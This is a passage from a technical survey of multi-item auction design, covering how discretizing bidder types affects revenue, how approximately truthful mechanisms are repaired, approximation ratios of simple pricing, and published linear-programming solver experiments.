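### How fine the grid has to be

A spacing of $\varepsilon$ needs about $1/\varepsilon$ points per item, and so $(1/\varepsilon)^m$ types per bidder. An accuracy of 1% means 100 points per item:

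| Items | Types per bidder | BIC constraints, two bidders | DSIC constraints, two bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 million | 2 trillion |
| 3 | 1 million | 2 trillion | $2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 5 | 10 billion | $2 \times 10^{20}$ | $2 \times 10^{30}$ |

This gives 1% accuracy for each item's value. With $m$ items, keeping the total gain from a lie below 0.01 requires a spacing of $0.01/m$, which raises the number of types per bidder to 40,000 for two items, 27 million for three and 31 trillion for five.

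The guarantee for revenue is weaker still. For one additive buyer with values between 0 and 1, Giannakopoulos and Hahn show that rounding down to a grid with spacing $1/K$ changes the optimal revenue by at most

$$\frac{2m}{\sqrt K} - \frac{m}{K}.$$

With $K = 100$, this is 19% of $m$, the most that all the items together could be worth. Reducing it to 1% takes about 40,000 points per item, or 1.6 billion types for two items. If the seller uses only separate prices or only a price for the full bundle, the error is at most $m/K$, so 100 points per item are enough for 1%.

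These are worst cases, and the error can be far smaller for smooth distributions. For two items with values uniform on $[0,1]$, a seller who rounds the optimal single-item price down to 0.66 and the optimal price for both items down to 0.86 loses only about 0.00003 in revenue.

When values range over several orders of magnitude, an evenly spaced grid is wasteful. *Simple and Nearly Optimal Multi-Item Auctions* rounds to powers of $1+\varepsilon$ and cuts off values that are extremely large or small. Powers of 1.01 cover the range from 1 to a million with about 1,400 points, and every value is within 1% of one of them. With $m$ items, there are still about $1{,}400^m$ types.

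### One buyer: a small discount on every price

With a single buyer, the seller can restore exact truthfulness by publishing the grid mechanism's menu and letting the buyer choose her favorite option, without rounding her type. This can reduce revenue, because a buyer who is almost indifferent between two options may pick a much cheaper one than her grid type would.

Suppose a buyer wants only one of two items, and the menu sells item 1 for 0.90 and item 2 for 0.10. A grid type with values equal to these prices is indifferent between the items, and the linear program assigns her item 1. A real buyer with values 0.902 and 0.108 prefers item 2, since she gains 0.008 instead of 0.002. The seller then receives 0.10 instead of 0.90.

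A 1% discount on every price fixes this. The prices become 0.891 and 0.099, so the buyer now gains 0.011 from item 1 and 0.009 from item 2, and the seller collects 0.891. The discount works because it lowers high prices by more than low ones.

Gonczarowski and Weinberg credit the general argument to Noam Nisan. Suppose no buyer can gain more than $g$ by lying, and the seller cuts all prices by the fraction $\sqrt g$. If an option was more than $\sqrt g$ cheaper than the one intended for the buyer, its discount is smaller by more than $\sqrt g \cdot \sqrt g = g$, which exceeds anything she could gain by switching to it. So she never switches to an option whose original price was more than $\sqrt g$ lower, and a mechanism that earned $R$ still earns at least $(1-\sqrt g)(R - \sqrt g)$. With $R = 0.5$ and $g = 0.0001$, it earns at least 0.485.

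Hart and Nisan (2024), in *The Root of Revenue Continuity*, turned this into a clean statement about distributions. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two distributions of one additive buyer's values, and let $W(X,Y)$ be the average amount by which her values have to change, summed over items, to turn one distribution into the other in the cheapest way. Then the optimal revenues satisfy

$$\left|\sqrt{\text{Rev}(X)} - \sqrt{\text{Rev}(Y)}\right| \le \sqrt{W(X,Y)}.$$

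The theorem holds for any number of items, for correlated values and for unbounded ones. The proof needs only two truthfulness constraints. Take a truthful mechanism with payments $s$, two types $x$ and $y$, and a number $\lambda > 1$. Type $x$ does not gain by claiming $\lambda y$, and type $\lambda y$ does not gain by claiming $x$. Dividing the second inequality by $\lambda$ and adding the two gives

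$$\frac{s(\lambda y)}{\lambda} \;\ge\; \frac{s(x)}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{\lambda - 1}\sum_j |x_j - y_j|.$$

If the seller divides all prices by $\lambda$, type $y$ makes the same choices that type $\lambda y$ made at the original prices, and the left side is what type $y$ then pays. So after a suitable discount, every type pays almost as much as a nearby type paid before. Averaging over types and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives the theorem.

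The proof also gives the size of the discount. If the grid mechanism earns $M$ and the grid distribution is at distance $\delta$ from the true one, the seller should cut prices by the fraction $\sqrt{\delta/M}$, and she loses at most $2\sqrt{M\delta} - \delta$. For two items with a spacing of 0.01, rounding moves the values by about 0.01 in total on average. If $M = 0.55$, the discount is 13% and the loss is at most 0.14, a quarter of the revenue. With a spacing of 0.0001, the discount is 1.3% and the loss is at most 0.015.

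The square root cannot be avoided in general. If a buyer always values an item at 1, the seller can earn 1. If the buyer instead values it at 0.99 with probability 0.01, the average value falls by only 0.0001, but the best revenue falls by 0.01, which is the square root of 0.0001.

The discount doesn't change the set of allocations, so a menu without lotteries still has none. A menu that prices each item separately still does so after the discount. A grid mechanism always has a finite menu, so it can only approach the optimum for distributions whose optimal menu is infinite.

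### Several bidders under BIC

Letting each bidder pick from a menu does not work the same way when there are several bidders. If bidders switch to other options, the distribution of reports changes, and under BIC every bidder's incentives depend on that distribution.

Daskalakis and Weinberg solved this by adding a preliminary sale. For each bidder, the seller draws a set of grid types from the grid distribution, called *surrogates*, and a set of imaginary competitors from the bidder's true distribution, called *replicas*. The bidder and her replicas compete for the surrogates in an auction that charges each winner the loss she causes to the others, so honest bidding is best. The seller then runs the grid mechanism at slightly discounted prices, using the surrogate each bidder won in place of her own type. Because the bidder's type and her replicas come from the same distribution, her surrogate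 follows the grid distribution exactly. The other bidders' averages therefore stay as the linear program assumed.

If the grid mechanism earns $R$, no lie gains more than $g$ in it, rounding changes each value by at most $\delta$, and the seller has at most $T$ items to sell, the repaired mechanism earns at least

$$(1-\eta)R - \frac{g + 2\delta}{\eta}\,T$$

for any discount $\eta$ the seller chooses. With $R = 1$, $T = 2$, $g = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the best discount is 20%, and the seller may lose up to 0.4. The bound shrinks with the square root of $\delta$, so it vanishes as the grid gets finer. *Multi-item Non-truthful Auctions Achieve Good Revenue* (2020) uses it to show that for additive bidders, the best BIC revenue on suitable grids comes arbitrarily close to the continuous optimum.

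To run the preliminary sale, the seller has to know what each surrogate is worth to the bidder, which is an average over exponentially many combinations of the other bidders' types. If the seller estimates these averages from samples, even a tiny error can make a lie profitable. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) avoids the estimates with an algorithm that uses random samples directly to match bidders with surrogates, giving each possible matching exactly the right probability. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and, for $n$ bidders with values between 0 and 1, loses revenue of order $n\sqrt g$. It also produces exactly BIC auctions when applied to the method that reduces revenue maximisation to welfare maximisation, which had given only approximately truthful ones.

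Conitzer and colleagues repair a mechanism without losing welfare. They draw an arrow from each type to every type whose outcome she likes at least as much as her own. If the arrows form a cycle that includes a strict preference, they pass the outcomes and payments around it, so that each type gets those of the type her arrow points to. Once no such cycles remain, they lower the payments of types who still want to lie, and of any types who would then envy them. With several bidders, they do this to each bidder's reduced form, and Border's theorem guarantees that an auction can still implement the result.

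The revenue loss is at most $g$ times the total number of types. With two bidders and 125 types each, if no lie gains more than a millionth, the loss is at most 0.00025. The method is therefore useful for cleaning up numerical errors in a finite program. The bound is useless for errors from a grid, because halving the spacing halves $g$ but multiplies the number of types by $2^m$, so the bound doesn't shrink.

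An example adapted from theirs shows why preserving welfare can cost a seller most of the revenue. A buyer has 100 equally likely types. Type $j$ values outcome $j$ at $j$ cents, outcome $j-1$ at slightly less, and every other outcome at nothing. The mechanism gives type $j$ outcome $j$ for $j$ cents and earns 50.5 cents on average. Each type above type 1 can gain almost a cent by claiming to be the next one down. If every type must keep her outcome, then type 2 can pay hardly more than type 1, type 3 hardly more than type 2, and so on, so everybody pays about 1 cent. A seller who gives up a tiny amount of welfare can instead leave type 1 as she is and give every other type $j$ outcome $j-1$ for $j-1$ cents. This is truthful and earns 49.5 cents on average.

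### Several bidders under DSIC

The surrogate sale does not carry over to DSIC, because it relies on averages over the other bidders' types. The single-buyer repair fails too, because bidders' choices can conflict. Suppose two bidders each want one of two items, and their values for both items round down to 0.5. The grid mechanism offers each bidder either item for 0.5, and gives item 1 to one bidder and item 2 to the other. If both bidders' true values are 0.5 for item 1 and 0.55 for item 2, both will choose item 2.

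Rounding each reported type down to the grid gives an auction that satisfies IR, earns exactly what the grid mechanism earns on the rounded distribution, and limits the gain from any lie to a small multiple of the grid spacing. Gonczarowski and Weinberg use this approach to get within any chosen distance of the best DSIC revenue, but their auction is only approximately DSIC. With one item, Myerson's auction is exactly DSIC after rounding.

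In 2018, Gonczarowski and Weinberg asked whether almost-DSIC auctions can earn much more than exactly DSIC ones, even for additive bidders with independent values. Nobody had then shown whether the remaining gains from misreporting can be removed in general with little loss of revenue. If almost-DSIC auctions can earn much more, a grid program could overstate what any exactly DSIC auction earns. The gap is small if the best BIC auction happens to be DSIC, because an almost-DSIC auction is also almost BIC and the BIC repairs bound its revenue. The 2025 survey by Curry and colleagues lists repairs only for BIC.

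*Limitations of Incentive Compatibility on Discrete Type Spaces* (2020) shows that a seller who can always allocate nothing to a bidder loses no revenue by requiring DSIC for the types between the grid points as well. Without that freedom, the loss can be arbitrarily large even for one agent. These revenue comparisons use the grid distribution, where the types in between never occur, so they don't bound the error from putting continuous types on a grid.

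One way to extend a grid mechanism to off-grid types and keep it exactly DSIC is a rule that Gonczarowski and Weinberg use for values missing from a sample. If one bidder reports a type off the grid, she picks her favourite option and the others get nothing. If two or more do, nobody gets anything. But when values are continuous, almost every profile has several bidders off the grid, so the seller earns nothing.

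For two bidders and two uniform items, Okada and Mikami avoided the grid by assigning virtual values that depend on both bidders' types and proving optimality directly on the continuous types.

### When no fixed grid comes close

The guarantees above all concern a single buyer or bidders with independent types. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Dütting and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every grid chosen in advance fails. A broker stands between the seller of an item and a potential buyer, and keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. The mechanism must be DSIC and individually rational.

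Two situations are equally likely. In the first, the seller values the item at 0 and the buyer values it at 0.5. In the second, the seller values it at 0.001 and the buyer values it at 1. The best mechanism charges the buyer 0.5 if the seller reports 0, and 1 if she reports 0.001. The broker earns 0.5 in the first situation and 0.999 in the second, or about 0.75 on average.

On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, the two sellers look the same, so the buyer's price must be the same for both. At a price of 0.5 the item always sells, and at 1 it sells half the time, so the broker earns about 0.5 either way. A finer grid does not help in general, because for any fixed spacing there is a version of the example in which the sellers' values are closer together than the spacing.

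The error comes from correlation between the two agents' values. A tiny difference in the seller's value reveals a large difference in the buyer's, and rounding destroys that information. If the values were independent, the seller's report would give no information about the buyer's value. The same error can arise in an auction, where the first bidder's price could depend on whether a second bidder, who never wins, has value 0 or 0.001. Correlation among one buyer's values for different items does not cause this problem, since Hart and Nisan's theorem allows such correlation.

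The difficulty is choosing where to put the grid lines, not having enough of them. Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that for every mechanism there is another that earns at most $\varepsilon$ less and whose trading region has a boundary made of only about $1/\varepsilon$ horizontal and vertical segments. A designer who knows the distribution in the example can put grid lines at 0 and 0.001, and the finite program then finds the optimum.

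When the broker does not know the distribution, Di Gregorio and colleagues take the candidate lines from the values observed in past trades. If the pairs of traders are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the average profit shortfall shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. If an adversary chooses the pairs, no algorithm can guarantee more than two thirds of the best mechanism's profit in the long run, the same ratio as 0.5 to 0.75 in the example.

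## How much simpler mechanisms lose

A seller can post a few prices instead of computing an optimal mechanism. Her loss is usually measured by the *approximation ratio*, which is the optimal revenue divided by the simpler mechanism's revenue, in the worst case over some class of distributions. A ratio of 2 means she always earns at least half of the optimum. Very simple mechanisms have small ratios if the items' values are independent, but the ratio can be infinite if the values can be correlated.

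### Separate prices or one bundle

For one additive buyer and $m$ items with independent values, the two simplest mechanisms are a separate price for each item and a single price for the bundle of all items. Either can do badly.

Suppose each item is worth at least $t$ with probability $1/t$, for every $t \ge 1$. Any price of 1 or more earns exactly 1 per item on average. But a million such items are together worth more than 12 million over 95% of the time, so selling them as a bundle earns more than ten times as much as pricing them separately. Bundling does badly with items that are rarely valuable but then worth a lot. For the earlier items worth $100^i$ with probability $100^{-i}$, the bundle earns hardly more than a single item does.

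*A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (2014), by Moshe Babaioff, Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier and S. Matthew Weinberg, proved that for any independent values, the better of the two mechanisms earns at least a sixth of the optimal revenue. In 2015 Will Ma and David Simchi-Levi lowered the ratio from 6 to 5.2. It stayed there until autumn 2026, when several groups improved it within weeks of one another. A team at Google got 3.52 with an AI system for finding proofs. Huang (2026) got 2.645 in *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions*, and Giannakopoulos and Hahn got 2.5.

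The ratio can't fall to 1, because a seller may have both kinds of item. Suppose her jackpot items would earn \$1 million at separate prices and almost nothing as a bundle, while her other items would earn \$1 million as a bundle and little separately. She could earn nearly \$2 million by pricing the first group separately and bundling the second, but either simple mechanism applied to all her items earns only about \$1 million. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that splitting the items into groups can earn almost twice as much as the better simple mechanism. Huang found an example with three bundles and a ratio above 2.11, and Giannakopoulos and Hahn found one with a ratio of 2.19.

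These are the best known ratios for one additive buyer, where $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is 2.9 for ten items and 5.2 for a hundred:

| Item values | Better of the two | Separate prices only | Bundle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | between 2.19 and 2.5 | at most $H_m$ | at most $m + 1$; can come close to $m$ |
| Independent, with virtual values that never fall | at most 2 | at most $H_m$ | exactly 2 |
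| Independent and identically distributed | between 1.19 and 2.15 | at most $H_m$ | at most 2.5 |

Giannakopoulos and Hahn used AI models to tune the numerical parts of their proofs. The models also generated slightly better bounds, but the authors left them out because the arguments were too convoluted, so the bound of 2.5 can probably be improved.

### The core and the tail

The 2014 proof uses a method that Xinye Li and Andrew Yao had introduced a year earlier. It splits each value at a cutoff into a *core*, the part below it, and a *tail*, the excess above. High values are rare, so the buyer seldom has two at once, and selling the items separately collects most of what the tail is worth. The core values are small and numerous, so their total is fairly predictable and a bundle price can collect much of it.

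A recent inequality turns this into a short proof. Let $r_j$ be the best revenue from item $j$ alone, and split its value $v_j$ at a cap $c_j$ into a core $z_j = \min(v_j, c_j)$ and a tail $y_j = v_j - z_j$. Giannakopoulos and Hahn proved by duality that for any caps,

$$\text{optimal revenue} \;\le\; \sum_j \max\{r_j, \mathbb{E}[z_j]\} + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_j y_j - \max_j y_j\Bigr].$$

We measure money in units so that the better simple mechanism earns 1, and we set every cap to 1. Then the $r_j$ add up to at most 1. Item $j$ is worth $t$ or more with probability at most $r_j/t$, since otherwise selling it at a price of $t$ would earn more than $r_j$.

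The last term of the inequality is positive only if at least two values exceed 1. The values of items $i$ and $j$ both exceed $u$ with probability at most $r_i r_j/u^2$. These bounds sum to at most $1/(2u^2)$ over all pairs, and integrating over $u$ from 1 to infinity gives at most $\tfrac12$.

For the core, $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2] = \int_0^1 2t \Pr[v_j > t]\,dt \le 2r_j$. Since the values are independent, the variance of the core's total is at most 2. If the total averaged 3.4, then by the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality it would exceed 1.8 with probability at least $1.6^2/(1.6^2 + 2) = 0.56$. A bundle price of 1.8 would then earn at least 1.01, but we assumed that no bundle price earns more than 1. So the core averages less than 3.4, the first sum is less than $1 + 3.4$, and the optimal revenue is less than 4.9.

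To get 2.5, Giannakopoulos and Hahn give each item its own cap, chosen so that the item's core is worth exactly $r_j$ on average. The first sum then equals the revenue from separate prices, and they complete the proof with a finer analysis of the tail.

### What one more buyer is worth

Huang's proof uses neither duality nor a cutoff. Let $S$ be the buyer's total value for all items, $u$ her utility, and $w = S - u$. Then $w$ equals her payment plus the value of whatever she doesn't get. If her value for item $j$ rises by $\delta$, her utility rises by at least $x_j\delta$, where $x_j$ is her probability of getting the item, because she can keep the option she had. So $w$ rises by at most $(1 - x_j)\delta$, and it can vary a lot between types only if the seller often leaves items unsold.

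For independent items whose virtual values never fall, Huang shows that the average revenue from one buyer is at most that of a second-price auction of the whole bundle between two such buyers. If $w'$ is an independent copy of $w$, the average of $w$ exceeds the average of $\min(w, w')$ by no more than the average unsold value. Revenue is $w$ minus the unsold value, so its average is at most that of $\min(w, w')$. This is at most the average of $\min(S, S')$, which is the auction's average revenue.

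By running the auction with a second buyer, a seller earns at least as much as she would from the optimal mechanism with one buyer, however many items she has, and she doesn't need to know the distribution. For two items with values uniform on $[0,1]$, the auction earns 0.767 with two buyers, while the optimal mechanism earns 0.549 with one. Each buyer in the auction faces a price that depends only on the other's bid, so each pays on average at most the best revenue from a bundle price. The two buyers together pay at most twice that revenue, so a bundle price alone always earns at least half of the optimum here.

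This doesn't hold for all independent values. Huang constructed distributions for which even the better of separate auctions and a bundle auction needs a number of buyers proportional to $\log m$ to match the optimum for one buyer. But a fixed number of buyers is enough to reach 99% of that optimum, however many items there are.

### Several bidders and other preferences

With several additive bidders, an entry fee replaces the bundle price. The seller announces a fee for each bidder, which may depend on the other bidders' reports but not on that bidder's own. Bidders who pay the fee compete in a second-price auction for each item. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) credits Andrew Yao, and later Yang Cai and co-authors, with proving that the better of this mechanism and selling the items separately earns a constant fraction of the optimal revenue when all values are independent.

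Suppose two bidders have values uniform on $[0,1]$ for each of 1,000 items. Second-price auctions earn about 333 and leave each bidder a surplus of about 167, which is quite predictable because it is the sum over many items. The seller can charge each bidder an entry fee 15 below her expected surplus given the rival's bids, and she will almost always pay it. Total revenue is then about 95% of the 667 that the items are worth to the bidders who value them most. Selling each item separately with Myerson's auction earns 417.

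*Simple Mechanisms for a Subadditive Buyer and Applications to Revenue Monotonicity* (2015) extends the result for one buyer to *subadditive* preferences, under which a bundle is never worth more than its parts are worth separately. The ratio is still a constant regardless of the number of items.

### Two items without lotteries

Since separate prices use no lotteries, their approximation ratio also bounds the seller's loss from ruling out lotteries. For two independent, identically distributed items, the exact ratio of 1.2785 means separate prices always earn at least 78% of the optimum. If the two distributions differ, a bound by Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny guarantees 62%, or 73% if virtual values never decrease as values rise.

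Separate prices fall short of the optimum by a factor of 1.2785 in the worst case, which has two items that are each worth at least $t$ with probability $1/t$. Separate prices earn 2, and a bundle price of $t$ earns $2 + 2\ln(t-1)/t$. The best bundle price, about 4.59, earns 2.557, which is 1.2785 times as much as separate prices. Bundling therefore reaches the optimum without lotteries, while selling separately loses 22% of it. In the worst known example with identically distributed items, the better of separate pricing and bundling earns 84% of the optimum.

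### Correlated values

The proofs above need independent values because they add variances and multiply probabilities. According to *A Multi-Dimensional Online Contention Resolution Scheme for Revenue Maximization* (2024), Briest and co-authors (2015) and Hart and Nisan (2019) showed that if one buyer's values for two items are correlated, no mechanism with a finite description guarantees any fixed share of the optimal revenue.

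In one construction, type $i$ values the two items at $t_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is a pair of non-negative numbers whose squares sum to 1. This type occurs with probability $1/t_i$, and the $t_i$ grow very fast. Type $i$'s total value is at most $1.42\,t_i$, and types with higher values are far rarer, so no bundle price earns much more than 1.42.

The seller offers type $i$ a lottery $q_i$, a pair of probabilities for the two items, at the price $t_i g_i$, where

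$$g_i = \min_{j < i}\,(q_i - q_j)\cdot d_i$$

and $q_0 = (0,0)$ stands for buying nothing. At this price, type $i$ doesn't gain by choosing an earlier lottery, and later ones cost more than both items are worth to her. She pays $t_i g_i$ with probability $1/t_i$, so the total revenue is the sum of the $g_i$.

This sum can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the lotteries lie on quarter-circles around $(0,0)$, each with a radius larger by $\delta$ than the one before, and $d_i$ points from $(0,0)$ towards $q_i$. Moving $\sqrt\delta$ along a circle reduces the component in the original direction by only about $\delta$. Each circle can therefore hold about $1/\sqrt\delta$ lotteries with $g_i$ close to $\delta$, which together contribute about $\sqrt\delta$ to revenue. If $\delta$ is a small enough multiple of $1/N^2$ for the $N$th circle, the radii stay below 1, but the total contribution grows like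 $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$, without bound.

A short menu earns little here. Anyone who buys an option at price $p$ values the two items together at $p$ or more, so no single option earns more than selling the bundle at its best price. A menu with $k$ options therefore earns at most $k$ times that bundle revenue, and a menu for two items without lotteries has at most three useful options.

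The construction works only if values span a very wide range. If the buyer's total value always lies between 1 and $H$, the best bundle price earns at least $1/(1 + \ln H)$ of the optimum, however the item values are correlated. For totals between \$1 and \$1,000, this guarantees about an eighth of the optimum.

The construction also needs a buyer who can take only one option. If she could buy a cheap lottery many times, she would almost certainly get the items at a low cost. In a *buy-many* mechanism, she can't gain by combining options in this way. Shuchi Chawla and co-authors proved that for any distribution of one buyer's values, item prices earn at least a fraction of order $1/\log m$ of the best buy-many revenue. *A Multi-Dimensional Online Contention Resolution Scheme for Revenue Maximization* extends this to several subadditive buyers, with a fraction of order $1/\log^2 m$.

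### Menu size and accuracy

A seller can also use a menu that is longer than a handful of prices but simpler than the optimal mechanism. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan (2016) proved in *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation* that, when item values are independent, a finite menu can achieve any share of the optimal revenue below 100%. The number of options needed depends only on the number of items and the permitted loss, not on the distributions, even if values are unbounded.

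If each of $m$ items has a value between 0 and 1, rounding gives a bound on the revenue lost by using a finite menu. Rounding every probability in an optimal menu down to a multiple of $1/K$ leaves at most $(K+1)^m$ options, since only the cheapest option with each set of probabilities matters. The rounding changes the buyer's utility from any option by at most $m/K$, and cutting all prices by a fraction $\sqrt{m/K}$ keeps her from switching to much cheaper options. For two items and a 1% discount, $K$ is 20,000 and the menu has up to 400 million options. If the optimal revenue is 0.55, the loss is at most about 0.015.

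With two items, the upper bound on the number of options needed to keep the loss within $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Gonczarowski's 2017 paper on optimal-transport duality gives a lower bound that grows only as $1/\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Cutting the loss by a factor of 10,000 can therefore require ten times as many options, and possibly far more. But the worst case is often irrelevant. In the earlier example with infinitely many lotteries, a single bundle price lost less than 0.1% of the optimal revenue.

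### Many bidders

Each additional bidder multiplies the number of type profiles, yet competition reduces what optimisation can add. For $n$ bidders with independent values uniform on $[0,1]$, the formulas in Kolesnikov and colleagues imply that running Myerson's auction separately for each item collects the share

$$1 - \frac{1 - 2^{-n}}{n}$$

of the full surplus, which is what the items are worth to the bidders who value them most. This is 62.5% for two bidders, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. No mechanism can earn more than the full surplus, so with a hundred bidders even the optimal auction improves on separate sales by at most about 1%. With two bidders and two items, the computed gain is 5.7%. As bidders are added, the linear program becomes unmanageable just as its solution stops mattering much.

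Kolesnikov and colleagues also state that posted prices, whether for each item or for the bundle, lose only a share of order $1/n$. This understates the loss for uniform values. With a hundred bidders, the best posted price for each item loses 4.5% of the surplus, and even an auction of the two-item bundle loses about 8.5%, because few bidders value both items highly.

Convergence also depends on the distribution. For exponentially distributed values, the highest of a hundred averages 5.19 times the mean and the second highest 4.19 times, so a second-price auction still leaves the winner 19% of the surplus.

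### Approximation schemes

A seller who wants 99% of the optimum needs an approximation scheme. A *PTAS* (polynomial-time approximation scheme) reaches a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the optimal revenue in polynomial time for each fixed $\varepsilon$, though the exponent may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. An *FPTAS* (fully polynomial-time approximation scheme) is a PTAS whose running time is also polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

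Several partial results exist:

- *Simple and Nearly Optimal Multi-Item Auctions* gives a PTAS for any number of additive bidders from one population, if item values are independent and have a monotone hazard rate, a condition that rules out heavy tails. The resulting mechanism is either a second-price auction with a minimum price for each item, or a welfare-maximising allocation with special treatment for a few items.
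- Kothari, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation Schemes for a Unit-Demand Buyer with Independent Items via Symmetries*, need no such condition, but their buyer wants only one item. They count menu options as the same if they differ only in the names of the items, and prove that a quasi-polynomial number of options is enough. Quasi-polynomial functions, such as $m^{\log m}$, grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than $2^m$. Their algorithm also takes quasi-polynomial time.
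- For a single additive buyer, Rubinstein gave a PTAS for finding the best way to split the items into separately priced bundles. The best split can itself fall well short of the optimum.

*Computing Simple Mechanisms* (2021) identified the quasi-polynomial algorithm as the only scheme that neither restricts the mechanism to a simple form nor makes extra assumptions about the distributions of independent items.

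When Daskalakis and colleagues proved exact optimisation hard in 2013, they left open whether an FPTAS exists for one additive buyer with independent values, and the question still appears to be open. It concerns sellers with many items, because the linear program has polynomial size when the number of items is fixed. With many items, the best guarantee from the two simple mechanisms is 40% of the optimum, and nobody has shown that a fast algorithm cannot reach 99%.

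## What linear-programming solvers have finished

Approximation guarantees bound the worst-case loss from a simple mechanism. To find the optimum for a particular distribution, a designer usually has to solve the linear program, and there are few published runs.

Conitzer and Sandholm reported the first results in 2003, in *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design*. They used CPLEX 8.0, a commercial package for linear and integer programs, to compute rules for settling a dispute between divorcing spouses, for deciding on one or several public goods, and for auctions in which bidders care about combinations of items. The solver also reproduced Myerson's auction. They changed only the list of outcomes, the types and the objective between problems, so the approach was clearly general. Later work has mostly tested how large a problem it can handle.

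### The 69-hour benchmark

The best-known test has two additive bidders and three items, with all values uniform on $[0,1]$. Dütting and colleagues allowed five values per item and required DSIC, which gives 125,000 unknowns and 3.9 million constraints. Gurobi, another commercial solver, took 69 hours to solve this program. Their runs on finer grids had not finished after more than a week. Six values per item give 20 million constraints, and seven give 81 million.

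To test the resulting auction, they drew bidders' values from the continuous distribution and rounded each report to the nearest grid point. They then measured three things:

- The average revenue was 1.53.
- The average *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting, was 0.019.
- The average loss of bidders who would have done better to stay out was 0.027 per bidder.

Selling the three items separately with Myerson's auction earns 1.25. A neural network that Dütting and colleagues trained for about nine hours earned 1.291 with regret below 0.001. The solver's apparent advantage of about 19% over the network is misleading.

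A single item shows why. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on $[0,1]$, and the seller uses the five grid points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The virtual values of the top three points are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the best auction for the grid earns

$$0.36 \cdot 0.9 + 0.28 \cdot 0.5 + 0.20 \cdot 0.1 = 0.484.$$

Myerson proved that no truthful auction for the continuous values earns more than 0.417. Rounding overcharges some bidders, who would do better to stay out, and lets others gain by lying. The extra 16% therefore appears only if we assume that bidders report honestly and never walk away.

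For three items sold separately, the same grid would raise the computed revenue from 1.25 to 1.452, most of the way to 1.53. Dütting and colleagues attribute the high revenue to the overcharging. But refunding the overcharges would cost the seller only about 0.054, twice the loss per bidder, so most of the excess probably comes from assuming that bidders report honestly.

### Solving for averages instead

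The reduced form shrinks the program under BIC, and researchers have run solvers on it at least twice. Belloni, Lopomo and Wang (2010), in *Multidimensional mechanism design*, studied a seller with one object that she can supply in several quality grades, such as basic and premium. They expressed the problem through each type's average outcome, so its size no longer depended on the number of buyers, and gave a fast test for violated Border and BIC constraints. Their algorithm starts with a random subset of the constraints, solves the program, adds constraints that the solution violates and drops some that don't affect the solution.

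In *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Auctions*, Kushnir and Michelson (2022) rebuilt this algorithm with GLOP, Google's free linear-programming solver. They used one to three buyers and two grades, and divided the range of values for each grade into 20 intervals, which gives 441 types. Their version always includes the BIC constraints between neighbouring types. Once the solution satisfies those, the algorithm checks every constraint, adds the violated ones and widens the neighbourhood.

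The solutions overturned two conjectures that Belloni and colleagues had drawn from their own runs. One was that revenue is almost optimal when buyers compete in a second-price auction for the right to be the only customer, and the winner then picks a grade at a posted price. In one of Belloni and colleagues' test cases, this simple mechanism's revenue matched the optimum to within a millionth. But for two buyers, each with both values uniform on $[2,3]$, Kushnir and Michelson found a gap of about one percent, and the set of buyers who get nothing had a shape that the simple mechanism cannot produce.

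The other conjecture, by Belloni and colleagues, was that the optimal mechanism in one example always sells because there are two buyers. They based this on Mark Armstrong's 1996 argument that a seller facing one buyer should always refuse to sell to some types. Kushnir and Michelson solved the example with one buyer and found that the optimal mechanism still always sells.

Armstrong argues that if everybody buys and the seller raises all prices by a small $\varepsilon$, she gains about $\varepsilon$ from each sale. If the set of types has a rounded boundary, only types near a single point stop buying, a share of order $\varepsilon^2$, so the increase is profitable. In the example, the types fill a rectangle, and a whole segment of one edge has zero utility. A price increase then drives away a strip of types whose share is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the seller can lose more than she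 gains.

In all of Kushnir and Michelson's other test cases, the set of types who get nothing was the same for one, two and three buyers. They offer this as a conjecture.

### Two items on a grid of 200 by 200

Kolesnikov and colleagues worked with several separate items and a much finer grid. They knew of no earlier implementation of the reduction to one agent, although the runs by Belloni and colleagues come close to being one.

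They first explain why the direct program is too large to solve even for two items. With 100 values per item, each bidder has 10,000 types, so two interchangeable bidders have 50 million distinct profiles, and the mechanism needs an allocation and payments for each. They also consider the program too large with ten values per item and four bidders, which gives 3.9 million profiles.

Their program instead describes one bidder's average utility as a convex function. Each grid point has three main unknowns, the utility $u$ and the two average winning probabilities, which are the slopes of $u$. A grid of 200 by 200 points therefore has 120,000 unknowns, however many bidders there are. The two difficulties are the supply constraint and the number of BIC constraints.

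**Supply.** Hart and Reny's condition limits how concentrated the winning probabilities can be, but it isn't linear. Kolesnikov and colleagues make it linear by turning it into a matching problem. Rank the bidders in the population from 0 to 1 and cut the ranks into $M$ slices. Slice $k$ has width $w_k$, and $t_k$ is the average probability that a bidder in it beats all $n-1$ rivals. Let $\mu_j$ be the probability of type $j$ and $\gamma_{jk}$ the amount of type $j$ that the seller matches to slice $k$. A type's winning probability $\pi_j$ for an item is possible if

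$$\sum_j \gamma_{jk} \le w_k, \qquad \sum_k \gamma_{jk} \le \mu_j, \qquad \sum_k t_k\,\gamma_{jk} \ge \mu_j\,\pi_j.$$

Suppose, for example, that two bidders each have a high or a low type with probability 1/2, and that there are two slices, an upper one with an average winning probability of 3/4 and a lower one with 1/4. If the seller matches high types to the upper slice, a high type wins with probability 3/4, the most that Border's condition allows when both bidders have the same reduced form. If she matches both types evenly to both slices, each type wins with probability 1/2.

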